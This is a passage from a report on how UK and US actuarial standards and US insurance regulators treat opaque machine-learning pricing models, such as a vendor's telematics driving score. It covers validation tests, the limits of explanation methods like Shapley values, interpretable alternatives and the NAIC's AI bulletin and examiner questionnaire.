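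The better reading of the guidance is that an actuary who picks a score because it predicts claims is using a third-party model, though the wording does not settle this. The other reading weakens the rule where models are hardest to inspect. Under it, the actuary must understand the model if the vendor installs its software at the insurer, but can argue that the duty no longer applies if the vendor runs the same software on its own computers and sends back the scores. The model and the customer's price are the same in both cases. Another worked example, using an outside vendor's score, would settle the question.

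### Understanding a model without reading it

Understanding does not have to come from the code. The Financial Reporting Council distinguishes a direct approach, in which the actuary reviews the code and the resulting parameters, from an indirect approach for models too complex for that. The indirect approach uses other tools, such as explanation methods. (It has nothing to do with indirect use. An actuary who runs a neural network every day can only understand it indirectly.)

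How much an actuary needs to know about a model depends on their role. Someone who develops a model may need to know its detailed specification and source code, and someone who validates it may need the specification and a view of how well its controls work. An actuary who only uses the model should understand well how it operates, its methodology, user controls, intended use and limitations. The FRC adds that an actuary may need to understand a model better if it is more complex or has more influence on decisions. ASOP No. 56, by contrast, requires less understanding from US actuaries when a vendor reveals less about its model.

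Under paragraph 3.8, actuaries should weigh the limitations of any analysis that helps to explain a model. If an actuary has done this analysis and still cannot understand the model because of its AI or machine learning techniques, the actuary "may be unable to comply" with P5.1 and may wish to reconsider whether the model is fit for purpose. P5.1 is mandatory, so an actuary who does not understand the model has not complied, despite the paragraph's tentative wording. The FRC's list of responses to a material limitation includes restricting the model's use, adjusting its output and abandoning it.

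Paragraph 3.8 deals with complexity and does not mention secrecy. P5.1 does not distinguish between the two, so a simple formula that a vendor refuses to reveal should cause the same difficulty as a complex model. Secrecy may be harder to overcome, because many explanation methods work by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. An insurer that receives only finished scores for real drivers cannot do this unless the vendor cooperates.

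### Five models for a motor insurer

One of the FRC's worked examples shows how an actuary might satisfy P5.1 with a complex model. An actuary at a motor insurer is considering replacing a GLM with a model that is more accurate but harder to understand. The intended user is the insurer's governance forum, which decides whether models and assumptions are appropriate for live pricing.

The actuary keeps the GLM as a baseline and trains several more complex models on the same data, including some designed to be easier to understand. The actuary ranks all the models by predictive accuracy on hold-out data, then applies several explanation methods to the whole portfolio and to individual policyholders. The methods include plots of each input's average effect and Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributes to the output. The actuary treats the explanation methods as models in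 their own right and considers their limitations. Shapley values, for example, involve approximations and assume that the inputs are independent, although age and mileage are usually related.

Each model then gets two further ratings, one for how understandable it is before any of this analysis and one for how explainable it is afterwards. For the second rating, the actuary asks whether the importance of the inputs, the interactions between them, and the output for given inputs all seem reasonable.

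| Accuracy rank | Model | Understandable without further analysis | Explainable after analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most accurate) | Complex model 1 | Low | Medium |
| 2 | Complex model 4 | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | Complex model 2 | Low | High |
| 4 | Complex model 3 | Medium | High |
| 5 (least accurate) | GLM | High | High |

The actuary recommends model 3, the least accurate of the four new models. The actuary rules out models 1 and 4, expecting the forum to require a model as explainable as the GLM. Models 2 and 3 both meet that standard, and model 2 is more accurate. But model 2 is inherently hard to understand, so its high explainability rating depends more on explanation methods that have their own flaws. The actuary prefers model 3 to the GLM because the likely commercial gain from better accuracy outweighs the extra risk from those methods. The report to the forum outlines how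 model 3 works, how it responds to the main inputs and which limitations of the explanation methods matter to the decision.

The example supports choosing a clearer model over a more accurate one, but TAS 100 does not require this, and another actuary could defend model 2 from the same table. A real forum should also expect more detail than the table gives. It ranks the models without showing the gaps between them, so model 3 might be slightly or much worse than model 1. The explainability ratings depend on what seems reasonable to the actuary, which favours models that confirm what the pricing team already believes, and a real discovery about drivers can at first look as strange as a data error.

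The actuary in the example also built the models and can run them at any time. Someone who buys a driving score can rank its accuracy against alternatives, but cannot fill in the last two columns without the vendor's help.

Another motor pricing example deals with bias. The actuary compares actual with predicted claims for different groups of policyholders and finds that the model is accurate overall but gives unbalanced results for some groups. The options include accepting the difference, adjusting the output and rebuilding the model without certain factors. The actuary also reports where average predicted costs differ between groups, and the forum, whose members include the senior manager responsible for pricing, decides whether the differences are acceptable. The actuary is responsible for finding and explaining the problem, while the insurer decides what to do about it.

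### A neural network for reserves

In another example, an actuary at a UK general insurer is investigating a neural network as an alternative to the chain ladder, the traditional method of projecting unpaid claims from how past claims developed. The intended user is the insurer's Model Control Board. The actuary rates the model risk as high because the network is complex and has many inputs, the Board's members do not know the technique, and critical parts of the business will use the results.

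The actuary teaches the Board about neural networks and tests the model on hold-out data. The developer records the random seeds, which are the starting values for the random steps in training, so that a reviewer can repeat those steps. The actuary also documents the open-source code and the reasons for the network's structure. The actuary then arranges peer reviews by a reserving expert and a machine learning expert, after agreeing with each what to cover. The Board approves the model.

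A reserving expert can spot an implausible answer and a machine learning expert can spot when training went wrong, but few people can do both, so two reviewers make sense. Firms may struggle to find the machine learning reviewer, given the shortage that Davies and colleagues reported.

After approval, the actuary decides to let the network update its own parameters as new data arrive. This removes two points at which a person would normally look, when data enter the model and when the model changes. The actuary therefore adds further safeguards:

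- The Board receives more training and frequent reports on trends in the predictions, and automated checks look for drift in accuracy or bias.
- Results outside an acceptable range trigger an inspection.
- The actuary defines the conditions that stop the updating, and the way back to a version that does not update itself.
- The insurer keeps a record of each update so that it can restore an earlier version.
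- Large enough changes in the output trigger a fuller review of the model.

An insurer could ask a driving-score vendor for most of these, especially notice of changes and the option of staying on an earlier version. But the insurer in the example owns its model, whereas a vendor with many customers may refuse to keep an old version running for one of them.

The FRC does not require a model to be reproducible under TAS 100. In its final example, an actuary develops a neural network to estimate national death rates and checks that it is stable, for instance by training it on different but similar data and by varying its settings. TAS 100 does not require reproducibility, so the actuary does not try to keep enough information for someone else to train an identical model. This is realistic for machine learning, but a reviewer years later may be unable to rebuild the model that produced a disputed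 figure.

### Proportionality and the profession's own guide

An actuary need not give every model the treatment that the neural network received. The Financial Reporting Council's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* on proportionality (October 2025) says that effort should match the nature, scale and complexity of the decision and the benefit to the user. Principle 5 uses words such as "sufficient" testing and "appropriate" governance, which let the actuary decide how much is needed, but P5.1 contains neither word. The Models guidance does let actuaries judge how much understanding they need, but a small budget justifies a short test more readily than it justifies not knowing what a model does.

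According to the Financial Reporting Council's *FRC updates proportionality guidance for actuaries* (2025), the October 2025 revision added a pricing example after stakeholders asked for more help with general insurance. In the example, an underwriter at Lloyd's needs the expected claims cost of an unusual risk for a negotiation the next day. The actuary adjusts past data, runs some deterministic models and reports on an internal template that already lists the company's usual data checks, assumptions and model types. The actuary fills in the rest, including the main limitations, and a colleague reviews the work. This is sensible for familiar models, but with an opaque one, choosing from a list of standard limitations could easily make an unfamiliar weakness look routine.

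The same guidance implies that a vendor's score can be material even if it has little effect on the insurer as a whole. In its example about life insurance bonuses, the changes in rates are mostly small for the firm, but the actuary cannot dismiss them because they could matter to individual policyholders. Similarly, a driving score might barely change an insurer's total premium but add 30% to one driver's bill.

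The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Ethical and professional guidance on Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) creates no new duties, and following it is not necessarily a defence against a charge of misconduct. Its most useful advice on third-party models is to agree who is professionally responsible for the data, the assumptions, the models and the final advice. The guide also says that a reviewer need not be a qualified actuary, and that an actuary who does not know the AI side of a project may be the wrong choice of reviewer.

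The guide is less definite about opacity. One of its examples of competence is that a model's design and output should be "readily interpretable". Taken literally, this would exclude all four complex models in the motor example. Elsewhere, the guide accepts that generative AI may need different approaches to explanation and may not produce reproducible results.

Its case studies are more practical. In one, a reserving manager wants to adopt a neural network that produces reserves about 10% lower than the existing method does. The finance director is sceptical because earlier reviews have often ended in increases. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries suggests outside challenge, running both models side by side for a period, and asking whether expert judgement would support the lower figure regardless of the model. The last of these matters most, because lower reserves raise reported profit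 today and the shortfall may take years to appear. In another case, a pensions actuary uses a chatbot to review client advice. The guide asks how the actuary can be comfortable that the advice still meets professional standards if the tool has replaced a human check.

### The international standard and Australia

The International Actuarial Association's *International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (ISAP 1, 2018) is a template for national standard-setters and does not bind actuaries directly. Countries can adopt it, adapt it, or confirm that their own rules are already consistent with it. The UK profession expects members' work to be substantially consistent with ISAP 1, and following TAS 100 helps them achieve this.

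ISAP 1's rules on departures are closer to those in the US standards than to those in TAS 100. An actuary who does not follow a "should" can still comply by explaining the nature, reason and effect of the departure in the report, but can depart from a "must" only where it conflicts with the law or the profession's code of conduct. ISAP 1's provision on reliance covers data, other professionals' opinions and supporting analyses from other people, but excludes assumptions and methodology. A driving score is also hard to classify under this provision, because it looks like data but embodies a methodology that the vendor chose.

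The Association has been revising ISAP 1, partly because of the growing use of AI, according to *Exposure Draft of Proposed Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (Martin, 2025). *Proposed Final Draft of Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (Martin, 2026) invited final comments by 29 May 2026.

The Actuaries Institute's *Practice Guideline 1* (2020) is Australia's adaptation of the international standard ISAP 1. The Institute's *Data Science and AI Professional Standards and Guidance* lists only one professional standard, which concerns continuing education. The other documents listed are the guideline, an August 2026 technical paper on adopting AI, and a 2022 note on AI and discrimination in insurance. Like the UK, Australia has dealt with AI mainly by adding guidance to general rules.

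### The driving score under UK and US rules

Suppose the insurer in the running case sold its policies in the UK and the actuary belonged to the IFoA. The Financial Reporting Council's insurance standard, *TAS 200*, has covered work on pricing frameworks since January 2025. This work also falls under TAS 100.

UK and US standards differ most clearly when the vendor will not explain its model. In the specimen US disclosure, the actuary admitted not knowing how much each input affects a driver's score. In a UK report, that would come close to admitting a breach of P5.1, and the disclaimer about the vendor's method would make things worse. The UK actuary would need to either learn the basics of boosted trees and get the vendor to score some invented trips, or leave the score out.

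The UK rules are stricter than the American ones only if the score counts as a model. If the UK actuary can treat it as data, the UK rules are more lenient, because the actuary need only establish that the scores are accurate, complete and appropriate, while the US actuary must still try to understand the vendor's model. The Financial Reporting Council has not settled which classification applies to scores from outside vendors.

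The two systems also differ if the chief executive bought the score and ordered the pricing team to use it. ASOP No. 41 offers a disclaimer in that case, but TAS 100 has no equivalent for models. The Financial Reporting Council holds responsible whoever has the authority to determine or veto the content of the actuarial work, and it treats a signature as strong evidence of that authority. An actuary who could have vetoed the report therefore remains responsible for the model in it. A UK actuary without that authority can treat the chief executive as the intended user, but must then make the score's limitations clear to the chief executive.

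Confidentiality could be a problem even when the vendor cooperates. ASOP No. 56 lets a US actuary leave confidential details out of the report, but a UK actuary must be able to show the intended user evidence of compliance on request. Any agreement that lets the UK actuary read the vendor's code should therefore let the governance forum see at least a summary of the review.

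## What can be learned about a model that cannot be inspected?

An actuary who cannot read a model can still test it, but how much the tests reveal depends on access. An actuary who has the model's outputs and the claims that followed can measure how accurate the outputs were. One who can also run the model can choose inputs and see how the outputs change. Only the code and training data show how the developer built the model and whether it was trained on the claims used to test it.

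| Method | What the actuary needs | What it can establish | Possible with a secret driving score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out test; actual against predicted claims | Outputs and later claims | How accurate the output is, overall and by group | Yes |
| Comparison with a GLM | Outputs, claims and the insurer's own rating factors | Whether the model adds to what the insurer already knows | Yes |
| Monitoring for drift | Outputs and claims over time | Whether the output or its accuracy has changed | Yes |
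| Sensitivity test, partial dependence, individual conditional expectation | Freedom to run the model many times | How the output moves when an input changes | Only if the vendor runs it |
| LIME, Shapley values | The same, plus a sample of typical inputs | Roughly how much each input contributed to one output | Only if the vendor runs it |
| Review of code and training data | Full access | How the model works, and which drivers and claims it learned from | No |

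### Testing predictions against claims

A hold-out test comes first, because a flexible model can fit the claims it learned from very closely and still predict next year's badly. The test needs a measure of error. For the number of claims, actuaries commonly use the Poisson deviance. If a driver has y claims per year of cover and the model predicted μ, the deviance is

2 × [μ − y + y ln(y/μ)]

or simply 2μ if the driver has no claims. The actuary averages this over all drivers, giving longer policies more weight. A driver with a prediction of 0.10 adds 0.20 to the total after a year without claims and 2.81 after a year with one. Lower is better, but the average never gets near zero, because no model knows who will have an accident.

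A low deviance reflects both calibration and the ability to tell high risks from low ones, which *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) treats separately. A model is calibrated if each group of customers paying a similar price covers its own claims. The Gini score, a common measure of how well a model ranks risks, is 0 for a model that charges everyone the same and 1 for a perfect ranking. It ignores the level of the prices, so doubling every premium leaves it unchanged. A vendor's high Gini score therefore gives the actuary no evidence that 1.30 is the right multiplier for the worst band.

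A model can also get the total right and be wrong for a group, as in this invented example:

| Driver's age | Drivers | Predicted claims | Actual claims | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–24 | 1,000 | $1.0m | $1.3m | 1.30 |
| 25–64 | 7,000 | $4.2m | $3.9m | 0.93 |
| 65 and over | 2,000 | $1.4m | $1.4m | 1.00 |
| All | 10,000 | $6.6m | $6.6m | 1.00 |

The young drivers each pay $300 too little, and the drivers aged 25 to 64 each pay about $43 too much. Similar errors occur with real data. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) fits four models to 100,000 records from a public French motor dataset, and each model is correct on average over its training data. One of them, a GLM, still underestimated claims for the youngest drivers and overestimated them for drivers aged 28 to 42. A model with readable coefficients can therefore also make this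 kind of error.

A gap in a small group may be due to chance. Drivers in Wüthrich's French test data made 7.35 claims per 100 years of cover. At that rate, 1,000 drivers insured for a year would make about 74 claims, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 9, or 12%. A ratio of 1.10 in a group that size therefore means little. Claim costs vary more than claim counts, so even a ratio of 1.30 might need a second year of data to confirm.

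The test result also depends on how policies are weighted. Policies last for different lengths of time, partly because drivers who write off their cars tend to cancel. Wüthrich constructs an example with premiums between 800 and 1,200 in which average claims match the premium at every price level if every policy counts equally. If longer policies count for more, as they should, drivers who pay less than 1,000 cost about 42 more than their premium and the others cost 25 less.

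The actuary also has to choose the groups in which to compare actual and predicted costs. The specimen disclosure used five bands of the driving score, but that test cannot catch an error spread across all five, such as a score that is too harsh on people who drive very little. A better test would add groups that the vendor may have handled badly, such as low-mileage drivers, drivers with only a few weeks of data, and drivers whose score comes from a phone instead of an in-car sensor.

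### Benchmarks, sensitivity and drift

The insurer's own GLM is the natural benchmark for the score. The actuary fits it to the same claims with and without the score and compares the two versions on hold-out data. If they do equally well, the insurer is paying for information it already had. Wüthrich describes a more revealing comparison, the double lift chart, which sorts drivers by the ratio of two models' prices and shows which model's prices were closer to actual claims where the two disagree most.

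Refitting the GLM also guards against charging drivers twice for the same miles. The vendor's score already reflects distance driven, and the insurer's rating table has its own row for mileage. If the actuary multiplies the existing 1.20 for high mileage by a new 1.30 for a bad score, some drivers pay too much. Refitting would probably lower the mileage multiplier.

A full sensitivity test would change one input, say from four hard-braking events per 100 miles to five, and record how much the score changes. The actuary cannot do this without the vendor, but can test how sensitive the price is to the score by moving every score three points up or down at random and counting how many drivers land in a different band. If a third of them do, the bands are too narrow for the quality of the score.

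Drift is a gradual or sudden change in how well a model works. It can happen because drivers or cars change, or because vendors update their software. Claims take months to arrive, so the actuary should also watch the scores. If 10% of drivers were in the worst band in March and 16% are in April, the vendor has more likely changed the model than the drivers have changed their habits. Having the vendor rescore an agreed set of recorded trips after each update would show directly whether the model had changed.

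### How explanation methods work

None of these checks shows why the model gives a particular answer. Explanation methods are meant to show this by running the model many times on altered inputs.

Partial dependence shows the average effect of one input. To find the effect of mileage, the actuary takes every driver in a dataset, sets everyone's mileage to 5,000, leaves the other inputs alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other mileages gives a curve:

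PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(driver i, with mileage set to v)

Here f is the model and n is the number of drivers. With 10,000 drivers and 20 mileages, a partial dependence curve requires 200,000 model runs. If a vendor agrees to score a dozen invented trips, the actuary can run a useful sensitivity test, but that is far too few for the curve.

Such curves can reveal unexpected behavior in a model. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) plots the effect of the policyholder's age on the size of claims in French data. The neural network's curve was almost flat. An actuary who expected age to matter would want to know whether the network had missed something.

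A partial dependence curve can hide differences between drivers because it shows only an average. Suppose night driving adds $200 to the price for half the drivers and subtracts $200 for the other half. The curve is flat, as if night driving made no difference. Individual conditional expectation draws one curve per driver, so both groups are visible.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of a driver's data, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. They only approximate the opaque model's behavior, and the approximation may be poor if its predictions change sharply with small changes to the driver's data.

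Shapley values, the most popular method, come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In pricing, the payout is the gap between one driver's price and the average price, and the players are the inputs. The share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that excludes j, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected price when only the inputs in S are known. The result is the average change in the expected price when j is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

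A model might set premiums from two inputs, mileage and braking, with an average premium of 500. For one driver, the expected premium is 560 given only the mileage and 540 given only the braking. The model's actual price, which uses both, is 660.

| Order | Mileage adds | Braking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage first, then braking | 560 − 500 = 60 | 660 − 560 = 100 |
| Braking first, then mileage | 660 − 540 = 120 | 540 − 500 = 40 |
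| Average | 90 | 70 |

The two shares sum to 160, the gap between 660 and 500, so a letter to the customer can account for every dollar. But high mileage alone adds only 60, and hard braking alone adds only 40. The other 60 arises because the two are worse together, and the method splits it equally between them. A model with no such combined effect, in which mileage always adds 90 and braking always adds 70, would produce the same explanation. *InstaSHAP* (2025) identifies such interactions as one of two things that Shapley values alone cannot capture, along with correlation between inputs.

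### Why explanations can mislead

The example required the expected price for a driver whose braking is unknown. With 20 inputs, each Shapley value involves 524,288 groups of known inputs, and for every group the software must fill in the unknown ones. It can do this in two ways, which agree only when the inputs are independent.

The interventional version fills the gaps with values from drivers in general. It may then have the model price someone who covers 25,000 miles a year but drives only two days a month. Few or no such drivers were in the training data, so the resulting price is a guess, and the explanation is partly based on it. Partial dependence has the same weakness.

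The observational version fills the gaps with values typical of drivers who share the known inputs, which avoids the impossible driver. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that an input the model ignores is then guaranteed a value of zero only if the inputs are independent. If mileage is correlated with night driving and the model uses only mileage, night driving may still get part of the credit. If a driver stopped driving at night because of that explanation, that alone would not change the price.

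Correlation also makes rankings of inputs unstable. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which carry much the same information. Training involves some randomness, so one run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the debt ratio. A ranking that describes each model faithfully must therefore change between runs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete when inputs are correlated in this way. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging Shapley values over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the order stable but reports ties between inputs that cannot be separated.

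Models trained for the same task can rank their inputs differently. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), researchers trained 100 models to predict credit card defaults and ranked each model's inputs by Shapley values. The credit limit came first in 96 models, but one repayment variable ranged from 15th to 61st place. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the models differed in accuracy by less than four percentage points, but two models shared, on average, only about three of their five most important inputs.

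Explanation software can give different reasons for the same prediction by the same model. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran the standard Shapley software on the same trained models and the same people, changing the random sample that the software uses to fill in unknown inputs. For one applicant whom a credit model rejected, the main reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. Disagreements like this were common across four datasets, even for predictions made with high confidence. Summarising the sample into a few typical people made the reruns agree more, but the explanations could then differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

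The choice of explanation method also affects which inputs appear most important. On a German credit dataset, LIME and the Shapley methods shared only six of their ten most important inputs, according to *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025).

Most of these experiments use credit or freight data, so their percentages may not carry over to car insurance. But the causes are general, and driving data are full of correlated inputs, such as distance, time of day, speed and type of road. An actuary who reports an explanation should therefore run it several times, treat closely related inputs as one group, and trust the leading input more than the order of the rest. If the vendor retrains the score every quarter, the reasons given for a driver's score may change even though the driver's habits have not.

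### How much accuracy do opaque models add?

Explaining a complex model is worthwhile only if it predicts better than a simple one. Recent comparisons on car insurance data give conflicting results, partly because researchers put different amounts of effort into each model.

Wüthrich compared a strong GLM, a neural network and LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, on the French data. *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* (Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2026) compares a GLM with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, and with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on millions of artificial datasets, on the same French data and a Belgian dataset. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) uses private data on accidental damage from 2012 to 2021. All the figures below are deviances on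 data the models had not seen, and they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Data | Predicting | GLM | Boosted trees | Difference from GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wüthrich | French, 678,007 policies | Number of claims | 0.454 | 0.444 | 2.3% better |
| Deprez and colleagues | French, about 678,000 policies | Number of claims | 0.296 | 0.344 | 16% worse |
| Deprez and colleagues | Belgian, about 163,000 policies | Number of claims | 0.551 | 0.583 | 6% worse |
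| Krúpová and colleagues | Private car data | Size of claims | 0.736 | 0.733 | 0.4% better |

The first two rows show opposite results from essentially the same data, probably because of tuning. Deprez and colleagues took XGBoost's settings from an earlier study and did not adjust them to each dataset, whereas a pricing team would try many settings. Their result is a warning against using a powerful program with borrowed settings, but it is weak evidence that GLMs are better. TabPFN, which they also left untuned, did worse than the GLM on the number of claims in both countries. On the size of claims, where data are scarcer, TabPFN was competitive, and XGBoost had the lowest deviance on the French data.

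Neural networks do best in combination with other models. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* covers Australian, Belgian, French and Norwegian motor data. In all four countries, a neural network that adjusted the predictions of boosted trees had the lowest deviance for the number of claims. On the Norwegian data, which have only four inputs, the gain was so small that the researchers considered the GLM sufficient. No model was consistently best at predicting the size of claims.

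A gain of 2.3% is larger than it sounds because most of the deviance is luck that no model can predict. In Wüthrich's test, charging everyone the same price gave a deviance of 0.480. The GLM reduced that by 0.025 and LightGBM by 0.036, so the boosted trees captured about 40% more of the differences between drivers. This matters in a competitive market because an insurer with cruder prices attracts the customers it undercharges. Wüthrich's neural network came close to LightGBM, with a deviance of 0.446.

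### Interpretable pricing models

Like a GLM, the explainable boosting machine is a readable model. It uses boosted trees but fits them to one input at a time, in rotation, so that each input gets its own curve. The software can then add a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs, such as driver's age and vehicle's age, which an actuary can view as heat maps. The prediction is the sum of the curves and the pair terms, on the same logarithmic scale as a GLM.

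Krúpová and colleagues found that this model, with pairs, had the lowest deviance of the ten they compared on claim size. It beat XGBoost by 0.2% and the GLM by 0.6%, but without pairs it beat the GLM by only 0.1%. The researchers had built the GLM from the boosting machine's curves, which improved the GLM's results. A neural network with one curve per input did 1.1% worse than the GLM, so a readable structure does not guarantee accuracy.

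The readable form also solves part of the explanation problem. When the model has one curve per input and no interactions between pairs of inputs, interventional Shapley values reproduce the curves exactly. In the XGBoost model, by contrast, the researchers found effects that depended on up to eight inputs at once, and ordinary Shapley values made driver's age look less important than it was.

Other researchers start from neural networks. The Actuarial Neural Additive Model, introduced in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025), gives inputs their own small networks. Constraints suited to pricing can drop inputs that contribute little, keep the fitted curves smooth, and force an effect to run in one direction, so that an extra past claim, for example, never lowers the price.

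A surrogate model is another compromise. The actuary trains a complex model and uses its partial dependence curves to decide how to group drivers in a new GLM. In the four-country study, surrogate GLMs had slightly lower deviance than conventional ones on all three datasets tested, but the improvement was statistically significant only on the French data. The surrogate and the complex model predicted 0.020 and 0.021 claims a year for a low-risk French driver, but for a high-risk driver aged 72 in Corsica, the surrogate predicted 0.361 and the complex model 0.519. An insurer that charges the surrogate's prices can explain them fully, but if it charges the complex model's prices, showing the regulator the surrogate does not explain what customers pay.

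The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, since a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary. She also argued that in high-stakes decisions a readable model is often just as accurate. The pricing evidence largely supports her. Insurers that build their own models should normally start with a readable one. They should use an opaque model only if it beats a well-built explainable boosting machine, not just last year's GLM. The motor insurance actuary in the Financial Reporting Council's example similarly gave up some accuracy for a model that was easier to understand.

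A large opaque model may still perform better than a readable one when the inputs are images, free text or second-by-second sensor readings, because nobody can draw a sensible curve for each input. A model with 40 curves and 60 heat maps is readable only in principle. Even a model that is easy to read doesn't show whether the patterns it has found are causal. Krúpová and colleagues point out that their curves describe the model faithfully but do not necessarily describe the world. When a score is bought in, the vendor chooses the model, and a readable model doesn't help the actuary if the vendor keeps it secret.

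### What remains unknown about the driving score

Suppose the score passes every test the actuary can run. It predicts the 2025 claims by band, age and mileage, improves the GLM, and stays stable for a year. The insurer then has good evidence that the score works on average for drivers like those it has tested.

The actuary still cannot explain why a particular driver is in the worst band. Shapley values for the insurer's own GLM would show only that the driving score raised the price. The vendor might supply reasons for each driver, but those reasons would come from an explanation method applied to a model the actuary cannot run. The actuary should at least ask which method the vendor uses, how it fills in unknown inputs, and whether the reasons for the same driver change from one run to the next.

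The hold-out test was fair only if the 2025 claims played no part in training, and the actuary has only the vendor's word for that. To remove this doubt, the insurer can store each driver's score at the start of 2026 and compare the scores with that year's claims, which the vendor cannot have used in training because they had not yet happened. This takes a year, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

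The tests also reveal little about drivers who were rare or missing in the data, such as those with very low mileage. Drivers who refused to share their data have no score, so if the insurer later makes sharing compulsory, the evidence will not cover the new customers. An unusual input, such as a phone that records bus journeys, may affect too few drivers to show up in any group the actuary checks.

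The actuary also cannot tell from accuracy tests whether the score stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. A score can predict claims well and still stand in for one, and car insurers do not normally record their customers' race.

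## What do US insurance regulators demand of insurers that use AI?

US regulators address their AI rules to the insurer, which has its own duties however well an actuary tests a vendor's score. Regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for AI, know which models they use, test them and supervise their vendors. The demands vary because each state runs its own insurance department. About half the states have issued a letter of expectations, while Colorado has a regulation that requires a company officer to sign a statement of compliance.

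### The Model Bulletin

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted its *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, which each state's insurance commissioner could choose to issue. Under the bulletin, insurers should maintain a written programme for any AI that makes or supports decisions in regulated activities such as pricing, underwriting and claims. Senior managers should run the programme and answer for it to the board or a board committee. Staff should keep an inventory of models, document how they built and validated each one, and keep testing for errors, drift and unfair discrimination after a model goes live. Insurers can match these measures to the level of risk, and may show that they comply with the law in some other way.

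Under the bulletin, an insurer should investigate a vendor and its model before buying. Where appropriate and available, the contract should include terms that let the insurer audit the vendor or receive an auditor's report, and that require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. If the driving-score vendor refuses audits to every customer, the audit term is arguably unavailable, and the bulletin does not forbid the insurer to buy the score anyway.

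The programme is meant to reduce the risk of "adverse consumer outcomes". The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a questionnaire for state examiners that takes many of its definitions from the bulletin, defines such an outcome as a decision that harms the consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. If a bad score raises a driver's premium by 30%, the increase doesn't count as an adverse consumer outcome if it is lawful. An insurer therefore needs to know what the state counts as unfair discrimination before it can say what its programme should prevent.

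By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). States can change the text when they issue it. Connecticut, for example, added a yearly certification for insurers based there. Some states not among the 23, including Colorado and New York, have their own rules. New York's insurance department issued a circular letter on AI in underwriting and pricing in 2024.

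A bulletin has less legal force than a statute or a regulation. In it, a commissioner explains how the department interprets existing laws and what it expects to see when it inspects a company. An insurer that has no written AI programme but charges lawful prices has probably broken no law. The penalties come from older statutes on rates, claims handling and unfair trade practices, which apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

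The bulletin matters in practice because the department can examine insurers and demand their records. A company without a programme would have little to show an examiner, and would be in a worse position if its model produced unlawful results. The NAIC's model law on unfair trade practices, which most states have enacted in some form, punishes acts that an insurer commits in conscious disregard of the law or often enough to suggest a general business practice. A pricing model applies the same error to every customer it affects, so frequency would be easy to prove.

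### A questionnaire for examiners

The bulletin does not specify what examiners should ask, so the NAIC has been writing a standard set of questions. It was originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, but by August 2026 the NAIC had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). The new name reflects that it supplements the handbooks examiners already follow, which still determine which companies they examine.

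The NAIC released version 5.0 of the supplement for public comment in September 2026. The schedule then called for version 6.0 in October, with a 14-day comment period, and a vote on version 7.0 at the autumn national meeting in November. The questions below come from version 5.0, and later versions may differ. Adoption would not require any state to use the supplement, because the exhibits are optional.

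| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | Where the driving score fits |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, with the GLMs, generative or agentic models and other machine learning models counted separately; a model inventory if the examiner wants one | One "other" model used in setting rates |
| B | The AI programme, described in a narrative or through a checklist | Answers on testing and monitoring vendors' models |
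| C | Details of each high-risk model: version, developer, limitations, tests, date of last test, any regulatory action over its use | A full entry, if the insurer rates the score as high-risk |
| D | Which of 24 listed types of data each model uses, and who supplies them | "Driving behavior" and "telematics", with the vendor's name |

An examiner would normally start with Exhibit A and might stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for minor tasks. Exhibit A separates models with a material financial impact from those with a direct impact on consumers. Setting rates counts as a direct consumer impact, so the insurer would have to include the driving score even if it barely changes total premium.

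The NAIC gives GLMs a separate column and, for this purpose, treats them as a machine learning technique that can also discriminate unfairly and needs proper governance. UK practitioners surveyed by Davies and colleagues were split on whether GLMs count as machine learning. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the changes from version 4.0, explains that separate counts let an examiner see whether a company uses only one type of model, in which case further questions may be unnecessary. Without separate counts, a car insurer with 30 ordinary rating tables might look like a heavier user of AI than one with a single neural network that decides every claim.

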